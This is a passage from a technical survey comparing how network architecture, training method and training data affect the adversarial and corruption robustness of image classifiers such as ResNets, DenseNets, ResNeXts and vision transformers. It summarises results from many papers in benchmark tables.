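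Attacks made on a more robust source network don't necessarily transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and tests one from each tenth of the ranking as a source. The correlations between robustness and transfer range from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness was not a significant factor. With only ten sources, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The test also compares defended networks with one another, so it doesn't contradict the finding that they can be better sources than undefended ones.

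### The 2026 transfer benchmark

Papers on transfer attacks often use different baselines, which makes their gains hard to compare. Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed more than 100 of these attacks and tested them under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (February 2026). For most attacks, they used ResNet-50 as the source model, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Their benchmark adds the skip gradient method to a momentum attack, so the fair comparison is with the momentum attack alone.

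| Victim | Iterative FGSM | With momentum | With momentum and the skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5% | 57.9% | 73.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7% | 37.4% | 45.9% |
| ViT | 7.5% | 14.5% | 18.9% |
| An adversarially trained network | 39.7% | 40.6% | 41.3% |

A paper that compared the last column with the first could report a gain of 28 points against Inception-v3, but almost 20 of those points come from momentum. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several newer attacks based on improved gradients did worse than an older one, variance tuning, and they blame unfair comparisons. Other papers had compared image-transforming attacks only with attacks that change the gradient calculation. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend comparing attacks of the same kind and then testing how well different kinds combine, since an attacker can use both.

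The skip gradient method no longer stands out among similar attacks. In the benchmark, its success rate averaged 46.5% over all 13 networks and defences, including the source network. Of the 16 other attacks tested that modify a convolutional source or its gradients, 15 scored higher, but four of them by at most half a percentage point. One of those four, linear backpropagation, passes the gradient through ReLUs as if they were not there, and also works on VGG.

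The most successful attack in that group had an average success rate of 86.4%. It first fine-tunes the source model so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training data more closely. Against Inception-v3 it succeeded 95.0% of the time, about twice as often as the skip gradient method with the same source architecture. How the attacker trains a ResNet-50 can therefore matter much more than how the gradient passes through its skip connections.

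Two tests of ResNet-50 may have used different versions of the network. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used library of trained models, has updated its ResNet weights using stronger data augmentation, and that the new weights are more robust. They recommend the new weights for future tests. They also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing, because the examples in many papers have fractional pixel values that an image file would round off.

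*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) separates the effects of architecture and data more directly. It covers all 3,540 source-victim pairs among 60 deepfake detectors, which are networks that try to recognise artificial images. Transfer was more common when the source and victim shared a backbone or training data, but which mattered more depended on the attack. An identical backbone had the largest effect under one attack, while shared pretraining and training data had the largest effect under a version of C&W. Some detectors that looked safe against one source were vulnerable to another, so a low success rate from a single ResNet is weak evidence that a victim is robust.

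## Adversarially trained networks compared block by block

At the usual perturbation budgets, PGD fools networks with standard training on almost every image, which leaves little to compare. Researchers who want to rank architectures at those budgets therefore train them adversarially first. *NERO-Net* (2026), a paper on designing robust networks by simulated evolution, points out that this makes the architecture's own contribution to robustness hard to isolate. Giving every architecture the same training helps, although one recipe may still suit some architectures better than others.

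### Four families under one recipe

In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) compared adversarially trained networks from all four families on CIFAR-10. They trained each network for 200 epochs with seven-step PGD, then attacked it with 100-step white-box PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last column below, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded.

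| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 77.38% | 44.38% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 78.38% | 45.10% | 42.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 79.15% | 45.35% | 42.7% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 9.1 million | 81.86% | 46.04% | 43.8% |
| Wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) | 36.5 million | 86.43% | 46.90% | 45.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 82.72% | 47.46% | 42.6% |

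Robust accuracy varies by 3.1 points across the table, while clean accuracy varies by 9.1. DenseNet-121 leads VGG-16 by 3.1 points under attack, but its clean accuracy is also 5.3 points higher. Among the images each network classified correctly, PGD fooled DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 at the same rate, and the ResNets were within 0.2 points of them. This rate was almost the same for networks with no skip connections, skip connections that add signals, and skip connections that concatenate them.

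Some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so sampling error alone is about half a point for each robust accuracy, and Guo and colleagues report only one figure per network. The 0.25-point gap between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 is well within that error.

The networks also differ somewhat from the standard versions of the architectures they are named after. This VGG-16 has about as many parameters as the convolutional layers of the ImageNet version alone, so it must lack that version's large fully connected layers. ResNeXt-29 has only two parallel paths, which makes it a weak test of cardinality. DenseNet-121 is the smallest network in the table, so size can't explain its lead.

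DenseNet-121's lead doesn't seem to come from gradients that are hard to follow, either. Guo and colleagues also attacked each network with examples made on a separately trained copy, which doesn't require the attacked network's gradients. DenseNet-121 still led with 59.34% accuracy, compared with 55.68% for the wide ResNet and 54.28% for ResNet-18.

### Do dense connections help?

Guo and colleagues concluded that dense connections make networks more robust. Their main evidence was an automatic search over small repeating units called cells. Each cell had 14 possible connections, each carrying a 3×3 convolution, an unchanged copy of its input, both or neither. That allows 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, cells. Guo and colleagues could not train them all, so they adversarially trained one large network containing every option, sampled 1,000 cells from it, and fine-tuned each for three more epochs.

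They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the 300 most robust cells from the 300 least robust, using only which options were switched on in each cell. It classified 98.7% of its training cells correctly. Nearly all its weights were positive, meaning that almost any added connection was associated with higher robust accuracy.

This pattern is weaker support for dense wiring than it looks, because cell size could account for much of it. A convolution counts as a connection and also adds parameters, so denser cells were usually larger. Robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of convolutions, and convolutions between neighbouring points in the cell contributed more than those on connections that skipped ahead.

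The search found networks more robust than any of the four families. The best, RobNet-free, has 5.5 million parameters and kept 52.57% accuracy under PGD, five points more than DenseNet-121. The two had almost the same clean accuracy.

But a lead of about three percentage points can reverse when the training method changes. Guo and colleagues had found RobNet-large-v2 more robust than a wide ResNet of similar size, by 50.26% to 46.90%. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Shihua Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) retrained both with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between a network's outputs for an image and for its perturbed copy. The wide ResNet was then more robust, by 55.90% to 52.79% under 20-step PGD and by 51.66% to 47.48% under AutoAttack.

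### Changing one part of the block

Shihua Huang and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks, changing one part at a time. They began with wide ResNets of 28 to 70 layers and mostly used TRADES with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They repeated each experiment with different random seeds, so their results include a measure of chance variation.

The first change was to pre-activation, which puts batch normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution. This substantially raised the robust accuracy of networks with basic blocks. Networks with bottleneck blocks were much less sensitive to the order, though the larger ones gained slightly. The wide ResNets used on CIFAR already have pre-activation, while the original ResNet-18 has basic blocks in the older order, so comparing the two mixes the effects of width and activation order.

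Basic blocks were more robust than bottleneck blocks in small networks but less robust in large ones. Inverted bottleneck blocks, which increase the number of channels in the middle of the block instead of reducing it, were not the most robust of the three at any network size.

The most complete comparison uses the largest networks, which have 33 blocks and 262 to 270 million parameters. All of these networks use pre-activation. Each row below adds one feature to the row above, except where the bottleneck block replaces the basic block.

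| Block | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | PGD accuracy, CIFAR-10 | PGD accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.51% | 56.78% | 29.76% |
| Bottleneck | 85.47% | 57.49% | 32.08% |
| With four parallel paths | 85.47% | 57.50% | 31.63% |
| With hierarchical convolution | 86.29% | 59.48% | 33.46% |
| With residual squeeze-and-excitation | 86.55% | 60.48% | 33.88% |

Parallel paths, the ResNeXt element, added almost nothing to robustness. PGD accuracy rose by 0.01 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.45 on CIFAR-100, where results varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs. Under a C&W attack, accuracy rose by 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on CIFAR-100. Shihua Huang and colleagues write that parallel paths consistently help the bottleneck across network sizes, but their figures for the largest network show at most a small benefit. With the basic block, the paths lowered robustness. In standard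 training on ImageNet, parallel paths had clearly lowered ResNet-50's error.

Hierarchical convolution made a much larger difference, adding two points on CIFAR-10 and almost as much on CIFAR-100. Like a ResNeXt block, it divides the channels of the 3×3 convolution into groups, eight in this case. But each group also receives the output of the group before it, so a signal can pass through several 3×3 convolutions inside one block, and later groups draw on a larger area of the image than earlier ones. Since the parallel paths were already in place, the table can't show whether hierarchical convolution would do as well without them.

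Squeeze-and-excitation needed a modification before it helped. In the standard version, the block averages each channel over the whole grid, feeds the averages through two small layers, and obtains a multiplier s between 0 and 1 for every channel. A channel u then becomes

s × u.

Adding this to the plain bottleneck lowered PGD accuracy by 0.62 points, although the same addition usually improves clean accuracy in standard training. Shihua Huang and colleagues suspected that it suppressed or amplified some channels too strongly, so they put a skip connection around it:

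u + s × u = (1 + s) × u.

The multipliers now lie between 1 and 2, so no channel can be zeroed out and no multiplier can be more than twice another. This version raised the bottleneck's PGD accuracy by 0.37 points with the same settings, and by one point when it was the last change added in the table.

From the first row to the last, PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 3.7 points and clean accuracy by only 1.0. The attack's success rate on correctly classified images fell from 33.6% to 30.1%. Clean accuracy accounted for the whole gap between VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, so this comparison is better evidence that a block's internal structure can affect robustness.

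Combining this block with a new rule for depth and width produced a family called RobustResNets. These are their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 beside wide ResNets that need about the same amount of arithmetic:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 85.46% | 54.42% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 85.51% | 52.80% |
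| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 87.10% | 56.29% |

RobustResNet-A1 scores 2.8 points higher than WRN-28-10 with half the parameters, while WRN-70-16 scores 1.1 points higher with seven times as many. The size of RobustResNet-A1's advantage depends on the training method. Under PGD, it beat WRN-28-10 by 5.2 points after ordinary adversarial training, 2.8 after TRADES and 1.7 after MART.

### Removing the skip connection

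Shihua Huang and colleagues restricted their study to residual networks because they considered the claim that skip connections improve robustness well founded, citing *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* by Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020). They also trained basic blocks without skip connections, but show the result only as a curve on a graph.

Cazenavette and colleagues compared each residual network with a plain network that had the same number of parameters but no skip connections. They trained both on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then attacked both networks with FGSM. When the first layer had four filters, the residual network was more robust at every depth tested, and adding layers made it more robust still. When the first layer had eight filters, the plain network was more robust at two depths. Cazenavette and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the residual networks reaching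 zero training loss very early and then no longer changing.

Their theoretical argument treats a layer with a ReLU as an approximate way to describe the input as a combination of as few stored patterns as possible. If two patterns overlap heavily, a small change to the input can switch the description from one to the other. The largest overlap between any two patterns is called the mutual coherence, and a lower value makes the description more stable. In this view, the whole network has one large set of patterns, and adding layers or skip connections lowers the minimum coherence this set can have. A trained network's coherence may still be far above that minimum.

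The experiment only weakly supports a general claim. Its networks were tiny compared with a wide ResNet and were trained in the standard way, and FGSM is a weak attack. The deeper plain networks also had trouble learning the task, which would lower their accuracy under attack too. Skip connections may therefore have helped mainly by making the deep networks trainable.

### ImageNet at a fixed size

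Most of these findings come from images 32 pixels wide, but in *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet. They kept the parameter count close to ResNet-50's 26 million for most of their tests. To keep the computation manageable, they used a fast form of adversarial training that generates its examples with FGSM and takes 15 passes through the data. They measured robustness with ten-step PGD at 4/255.

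They also trained existing networks of various sizes in the same way:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 8 million | 52.29% | 28.72% | 45.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 25 million | 57.33% | 33.08% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 56.09% | 30.43% | 45.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 29 million | 59.80% | 35.35% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 61.55% | 35.85% | 41.8% |

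The families differ more here than they did on CIFAR-10. Under attack, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 are 2.7 and 4.9 points more accurate than ResNet-50, which is similar in size, and their higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. DenseNet-161 nearly matches ResNet-152 with half the parameters. This comparison doesn't include VGG, but *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) uses ImageNet versions of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and four ResNets, all adversarially trained for 90 epochs with the same L2-limited recipe.

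ResNeXt-50's lead over ResNet-50 may not come mainly from its parallel paths. *RobArch* varies the number of groups in ResNet-50's 3×3 convolutions and adjusts the width to keep the model's size constant. PGD accuracy was 30.43% with one group, 32.09% with two, 31.52% with four, 30.07% with eight and 31.03% with sixteen. If parallel paths were the main cause, accuracy should rise more steadily with the number of groups. ResNeXt-50 also has twice as many channels in its first 3×3 convolutions as ResNet-50, and the combination of extra channels and parallel paths may matter more than the number of paths.

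The results for dense connections are also puzzling. When Peng and colleagues let each ResNet-50 block draw on the outputs of two to five earlier blocks, PGD accuracy ranged from 29.39% to 30.73%. They concluded that dense connections do not help, which contradicts Guo and colleagues and seems inconsistent with DenseNet-161's result. However, the parameter count stayed at 25.56 million, so the extra connections apparently had no weights of their own, unlike those in a real DenseNet. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, such connections had not improved a ResNet's clean accuracy either. The test by Peng and colleagues is therefore evidence against adding such connections to a ResNet, but it provides little evidence about DenseNet.

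The standard squeeze-and-excitation module, which had lowered robustness on CIFAR-10, raised ResNet-50's PGD accuracy on ImageNet from 30.43% to 32.64%, with 2.2 million extra parameters. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much of the same team, suggests that the difference is explained by the reduction ratio, which sets how far the module's first small layer compresses the channel averages. Shihua Huang and colleagues had used a ratio of 16, while *RobArch* used 4. In a new test with wide ResNets, robustness fell as the ratio rose, but it dropped below that of the unmodified network only at ratios above 32. A ratio of 16 should therefore have been harmless, so something else must have contributed to the loss on CIFAR-10.

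Batch normalisation, which made VGG more vulnerable under standard training, was hard to improve on in adversarially trained networks. Replacing it with instance normalisation cut ResNet-50's PGD accuracy to 8.54%, and Shihua Huang and colleagues also found batch normalisation the best choice overall. Removing only the first of the three normalisation layers in each block raised PGD accuracy slightly, to 31.61%.

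Changing the activation function improved robustness more than most changes to the connections did. SiLU is similar to ReLU but has a smooth curve at zero, where ReLU has a sharp corner. Replacing ReLU with SiLU throughout ResNet-50 raised its accuracy under PGD attack to 34.07%. On CIFAR-10, Shihua Huang and colleagues found that smooth functions seldom beat ReLU under their basic training recipe but did under a longer one, which suggests that the benefit depends on the training settings.

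Changes that improved robustness individually did not always work well together. Three adjustments to ResNet-50's width each raised PGD accuracy, to between 31.26% and 32.09%, but combining them gave 31.04%. Peng and colleagues therefore added features one at a time and kept only those that still helped. The resulting network, RobArch-S, reached 39.88%. The two largest gains, of 2.9 points each, came from redistributing depth and switching to SiLU.

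When trained again with full PGD training, RobArch-S kept 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.96% for a ResNet-50 of the same size and 38.14% for a wide ResNet with 69 million parameters. The nine-point gain over the same-size ResNet-50 is the strongest evidence in these studies that architecture matters after adversarial training, though it came from several changes rather than the choice of network family.

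### Depth against width

Adding layers or channels usually adds parameters too, which makes it hard to tell whether depth or width is better for robustness. Earlier studies disagreed. According to Shihua Huang and colleagues, one team found deeper networks more robust, another found no clear relationship, and a third found that width helps large networks while depth helps only with certain starting weights.

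Hanxun Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* that robustness depends on the position of the layers as well as their number. They took WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each, and tried 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage, adversarially training all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It had half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with more than 80 million.

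The top five networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust, while removing them from the last stage made it more robust. Narrowing the stages had a similar effect, up to a point.

Hanxun Huang and colleagues offer a partial explanation through the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a network's output can change:

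‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

They proved an upper bound on L for networks with random weights. If each of n fully connected layers has h units and weights with standard deviation σ, the bound becomes

L ≤ (2σ√h)ⁿ.

Extra width increases the quantity in brackets, and extra depth raises it to a higher power. When that quantity is above 1, the limit on L grows exponentially with depth. This could explain why a bigger network is not always more robust. But it also suggests that depth should be more harmful than width, and later experiments found the reverse. The mismatch is not very surprising, since the proof concerns random weights and adversarial training changes the weights to make the output more stable.

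Shihua Huang and colleagues extended the search to 343 settings for depth and 512 for width. Neither total depth nor total width had a substantial correlation with robustness, but the distribution again mattered. The best networks had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the first two. The researchers then traded depth against width at a fixed amount of arithmetic, using the ratio

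r = total blocks / (total blocks + total widening factors).

The widening factors are the multipliers written as k in wide ResNets. Robustness peaked when r was about 0.7 (the 7:3 rule) and fell quickly beyond it. RobustResNet-A1 has 14, 14 and 7 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so r = 35/(35 + 15) = 0.7. WRN-28-10 has four blocks and a factor of 10 in each of its three stages, so r = 12/(12 + 30), or about 0.29, which makes it much too wide and shallow by this standard. However, 0.7 has no meaning outside this family, because it depends on how many channels a widening factor of 1 stands for.

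Deeper networks also did better on ImageNet. These networks from *RobArch* all have 25 to 26 million parameters, so each added block requires narrower layers.

| Blocks in the four stages | Channels in the first stage | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 1 | 768 | 54.28% | 29.10% |
| 2, 4, 7, 1 | 648 | 57.25% | 31.52% |
| 5, 8, 13, 1 | 512 | 57.24% | 33.05% |
| 8, 12, 20, 2 | 424 | 57.74% | 33.15% |
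| 10, 16, 26, 2 | 376 | 61.36% | 27.23% |
| 20, 32, 52, 4 | 272 | 55.76% | 31.31% |

The fifth network has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. This is catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of training with one-step attacks in which a network learns to resist FGSM but loses its resistance to PGD. The fast training method may therefore explain part of the apparent limit on depth.

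*Robust Principles* replaces the 7:3 rule with one that works for any number of stages. For every stage except the last, it divides the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions by the number of blocks, then averages the results. For ResNet-50 this gives

(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = 32.

In a random sample of ImageNet networks about the size of ResNet-50, the most robust had width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. These networks were deeper and narrower than ResNet-50, which agrees with the results on CIFAR-10. Ratios near zero made training unstable.

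Hanxun Huang and colleagues report that shrinking the last stage also makes VGGs and DenseNets more robust. DenseNet's last stage is already light, which may partly explain why it does well in both comparisons of families. Adversarially training a standard DenseNet alongside one whose growth rate doubles from block to block could test this, because the second has the same dense connections but a much heavier final stage.

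## Architecture weighed against training method and data

Researchers can test how architecture affects robustness by training different networks the same way, and how training affects it by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the training. Facebook made the second kind of test possible by releasing ResNeXt-101 networks trained on about a billion Instagram images. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) compared one of them with a network of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images.

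### ResNeXt and a billion Instagram images

The Instagram images had noisy labels, so Facebook trained the networks on them first and then fine-tuned the networks by continuing the training on ImageNet. The two matched networks each have 32 parallel paths of width 8. Orhan also tested three wider Instagram-trained versions, the largest with 829 million parameters.

In the table, corruption error is the ImageNet-C score, where lower is better. The relative score subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much worse the network gets when the images are corrupted. The last two columns give accuracy under white-box PGD with a perturbation budget of about 15/255, almost four times the usual ImageNet budget.

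| Paths × width | Training images | Clean accuracy | Corruption error | Relative score | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 8 | ImageNet | 79.3% | 66.6 | 91.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 32 × 8 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 82.2% | 51.7 | 65.6 | 34.4% | 0.1% |
| 32 × 16 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 84.2% | 48.8 | 65.0 | 40.7% | 0.3% |
| 32 × 32 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 85.1% | 47.0 | 63.8 | 30.6% | 0.1% |
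| 32 × 48 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 85.4% | 45.7 | 61.8 | 29.7% | 0.0% |

Training on Instagram data lowered the corruption error by 14.9 points without any change to the architecture. Making the paths six times as wide lowered it by another 6.0 points. On the relative score, the new data improved the result by 25.5 points and the extra width by 3.8. Orhan credits the difference between the matched networks to the training data, though the Instagram network also had much more training.

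The Instagram-trained network's advantage under PGD nearly disappeared when the attack ran for more steps. After 10 steps, it still classified 34.4% of images correctly, while the same architecture trained on ImageNet classified none correctly. This was also better than the 27.9% for an Inception-v3 defended with an early form of adversarial training. After 50 steps, however, the Instagram-trained network's accuracy was only 0.1%. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 fell only from 55.7% to 47.9% when the attack was extended from 10 to 50 steps.

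The perturbation budget stayed the same, so a successful adversarial change existed within it for nearly every image, and ten steps were too few to find it. Orhan doesn't establish why short attacks are less effective against the Instagram-trained networks, but a test of their internal features suggests that these are as fragile as those of ordinary networks. Orhan altered images to activate a chosen unit near the end of the network as strongly as possible. In adversarially trained networks, this produces recognisable patterns that differ from unit to unit. In the largest Instagram-trained network, the altered images looked almost the same as the originals, so barely visible changes were enough to activate the unit strongly.

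The Instagram-trained network also did better against adversarial examples made on a ResNeXt-50. Its accuracy fell by 3.9 points, compared with 9.4 for its ImageNet-trained counterpart. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the ResNeXt-50 and the counterpart were both trained on ImageNet, and Hwang and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer much less well between copies of ResNet-50 that were trained differently.

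Training data can also change how much a network relies on shape rather than texture. One test uses pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counts how often the network classifies by shape. Training on Instagram images raised the ResNeXt's score from 25.9% to 39.1%, compared with 95.9% for people. Orhan also cites a larger change in ResNet-50, from 22.1% to 81%, after training designed to favour shape.

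### Corruption robustness across the families

Hendrycks and Dietterich had already used ImageNet-C to compare architectures trained on ImageNet alone. They grouped DenseNet and ResNeXt as designs that combine more features than a ResNet does.

| Network | Clean top-1 error | Corruption error | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
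| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, 64 paths of width 4 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on damaged ones, so higher clean accuracy can't explain its advantage. ResNeXt-50 improved on ResNet-50 by 8.5 points at about the same size. Larger networks did better within both families.

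Architecture alone does not explain these gaps. The ResNeXt-101 in this table and the ImageNet-only one in Orhan's comparison have the same total width across their paths, yet their corruption errors are 62.2 and 66.6. This difference is larger than the one between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and could come from the number of paths or from how the two models were trained.

Later training methods improved ResNet-50 more than changing the network family had. In Croce and colleagues' RobustBench tables, a standard ResNet-50 classifies 39.48% of corrupted ImageNet images correctly. AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, raises this to 49.33%, and a related method, NoisyMix, raises it to 53.28%. The best network in the table is DeiT-B, a transformer, with 67.55%.

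When both are trained with AugMix, a ResNeXt-29 scores 89.09% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a wide ResNet scores 88.82%. The gap is about one percentage point on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training does not replace methods such as AugMix on ImageNet, where an adversarially trained wide ResNet-50 scores 36.09% on the corrupted images, below the standard ResNet-50.

### Forty pre-trained networks

For their own task, many users fine-tune a network already trained on a large dataset instead of training a classifier from random weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests which choices matter when that fine-tuning is adversarial.

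The experiment used 40 pre-trained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters. They cover 19 architectures, and only ResNet-50 comes from the four families. ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design, updates ResNet with features from transformers. Swin is a transformer that mostly compares patches within small windows of the image, and hybrids such as CoAtNet combine convolution with attention.

The researchers fine-tuned each of the 40 networks with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES. They ran each combination three ways, updating all the weights for 50 epochs, all the weights for 5 epochs, and only the final layer for 50 epochs. Repeating this on six small datasets, including flowers, pets, cars and satellite pictures, gave 1,440 training set-ups. The largest training set had fewer than 7,000 images.

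Each network was tested in five ways per dataset: on clean images, on common corruptions, and against AutoAttack under L∞, L2 and L1 limits. Training used only the L∞ limit, 4/255. The paper adds up each network's 30 accuracies, and the averages used here are those totals divided by 30.

ConvNeXt-B performed best overall, averaging 66.0% with TRADES and 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning mattered a great deal, since no network exceeded 25.8% after 5 epochs, or 30.4% when only the final layer was trained.

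The next table covers six networks of 25 to 30 million parameters, all pre-trained with labels on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and fully fine-tuned for 50 epochs.

| Network | Type | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 47.3% | 52.0% |
| CoAtNet-0 | Hybrid | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 34.4% | 33.3% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 9.1% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 26.3% | 29.6% |
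| DeiT-S | Transformer | 28.0% | 22.9% |

Architecture matters here. ConvNeXt-T beats ResNet-50 by more than 20 points with either loss, though their pre-training recipes also differed. Both are convolutional, so the broad type of network explains little. The loss also matters, but its effect depends on the network. Switching to TRADES raises CoAtNet-0 by 19.5 points but lowers DeiT-S by 5.1, which reverses the order of DeiT-S and ViT-S.

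Across the whole experiment, TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid networks more than transformers, and large networks more than small ones. Large networks also did better in general. Hybrids were the best choice among the smallest networks.

Pre-training data had no uniform effect either. The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million images in more than 20,000 classes. With TRADES, pre-training on the full collection instead of the usual 1,000 classes raised ConvNeXt-B from 54.7% to 66.0% but lowered ViT-B from 41.7% to 30.7%. The smaller ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S lost two or three points.

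ResNet-50 shows how far a ranking can depend on the recipe. These are its places among the 80 combinations of network and loss:

| ResNet-50's pre-training | Fine-tuning loss | Rank after 5 epochs | Rank after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adversarial training | 75th | 64th |
| Standard | TRADES | 71st | 65th |
| Adversarial | Adversarial training | 2nd | 36th |
| Adversarial | TRADES | 4th | 45th |

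The architecture is the same in every row. Adversarial pre-training is a large advantage when fine-tuning is short, because the network starts out with some robustness. The advantage shrinks with longer fine-tuning, as the other networks become more robust.

These ranks also depend on the scoring system, which gives a network points in each of the 30 tests for every competitor it beats, whatever the margin. After 5 epochs, the ConvNeXt-B that won the 50-epoch comparison ranked 57th by points but 6th by average accuracy.

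The researchers tuned learning rates separately for each combination, whereas earlier comparisons gave every network identical settings. This made a network less likely to lose because the shared settings didn't suit it. However, each search had the same limit on computing time, so slower networks got fewer attempts. The results also come from small datasets, where convolution's built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in an image may be especially useful.

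### More images or a larger network?

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 pretrained networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks needed no access to the network and changed images visibly, for example with shifted colours, geometric masks, pasted objects and the ImageNet-C corruptions. The results therefore can't be compared with accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack.

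Fitted to the number of training images alone, the average attack success rate in percent was

55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(images).

Every tenfold increase in data thus lowered the success rate by about 3 points. A separate fit gave 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But larger networks usually have larger training sets (the correlation here was 0.59), so the first formula gives data some of the credit that belongs to size. Zimmerli and colleagues then fitted both together:

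137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters).

A thousandfold increase in data, roughly the difference between ImageNet and Instagram, lowers the predicted attack success rate by 9.5 points in the first formula and by 1.4 points in the joint one. For ResNet-50, with 25.6 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, the joint formula gives 42%. The actual rate was close to 50%, so ResNet-50 did worse than predicted from its size and data.

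The joint fit still can't separate the effect of size from the other differences between these networks. DINOv2-G, a transformer trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two networks trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close but did not match it. Data quality may therefore matter more than quantity. Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images covered with geometric masks, and it became nearly as good as people at recognising images despite them. The improvement carried over to masks of other shapes but not of other colours.

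Extra data has a much clearer benefit when the training is adversarial. In RobustBench's results for networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), WRN-70-16 kept 57.14% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% when trained with additional images. The much smaller WRN-28-10 reached 62.76% with additional images. The extra data therefore raised WRN-70-16's accuracy by 8.7 points, while its lead over the smaller network was 3.1 points when both had extra data.

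The additional images can also be artificial. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million images generated by a diffusion model. With these, a pre-activation ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, more than the WRN-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, even though the WRN-70-16 has over 20 times as many parameters.

Adversarial training also works on datasets as large as the one in the Instagram experiment. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) adversarially trained a very large vision transformer, ViT-g, on DataComp-1B, which has more than a billion images. The model's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 11.4 points above the previous L∞ record. A billion images seem to help a great deal when combined with adversarial training, although without it they gave ResNeXt almost no lasting resistance to PGD.

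### Convolutional networks against transformers

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) reported results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They wanted to know whether robust networks classify ambiguous images as people do, not to rank architectures, but their figures are easy to misread as a ranking.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
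|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
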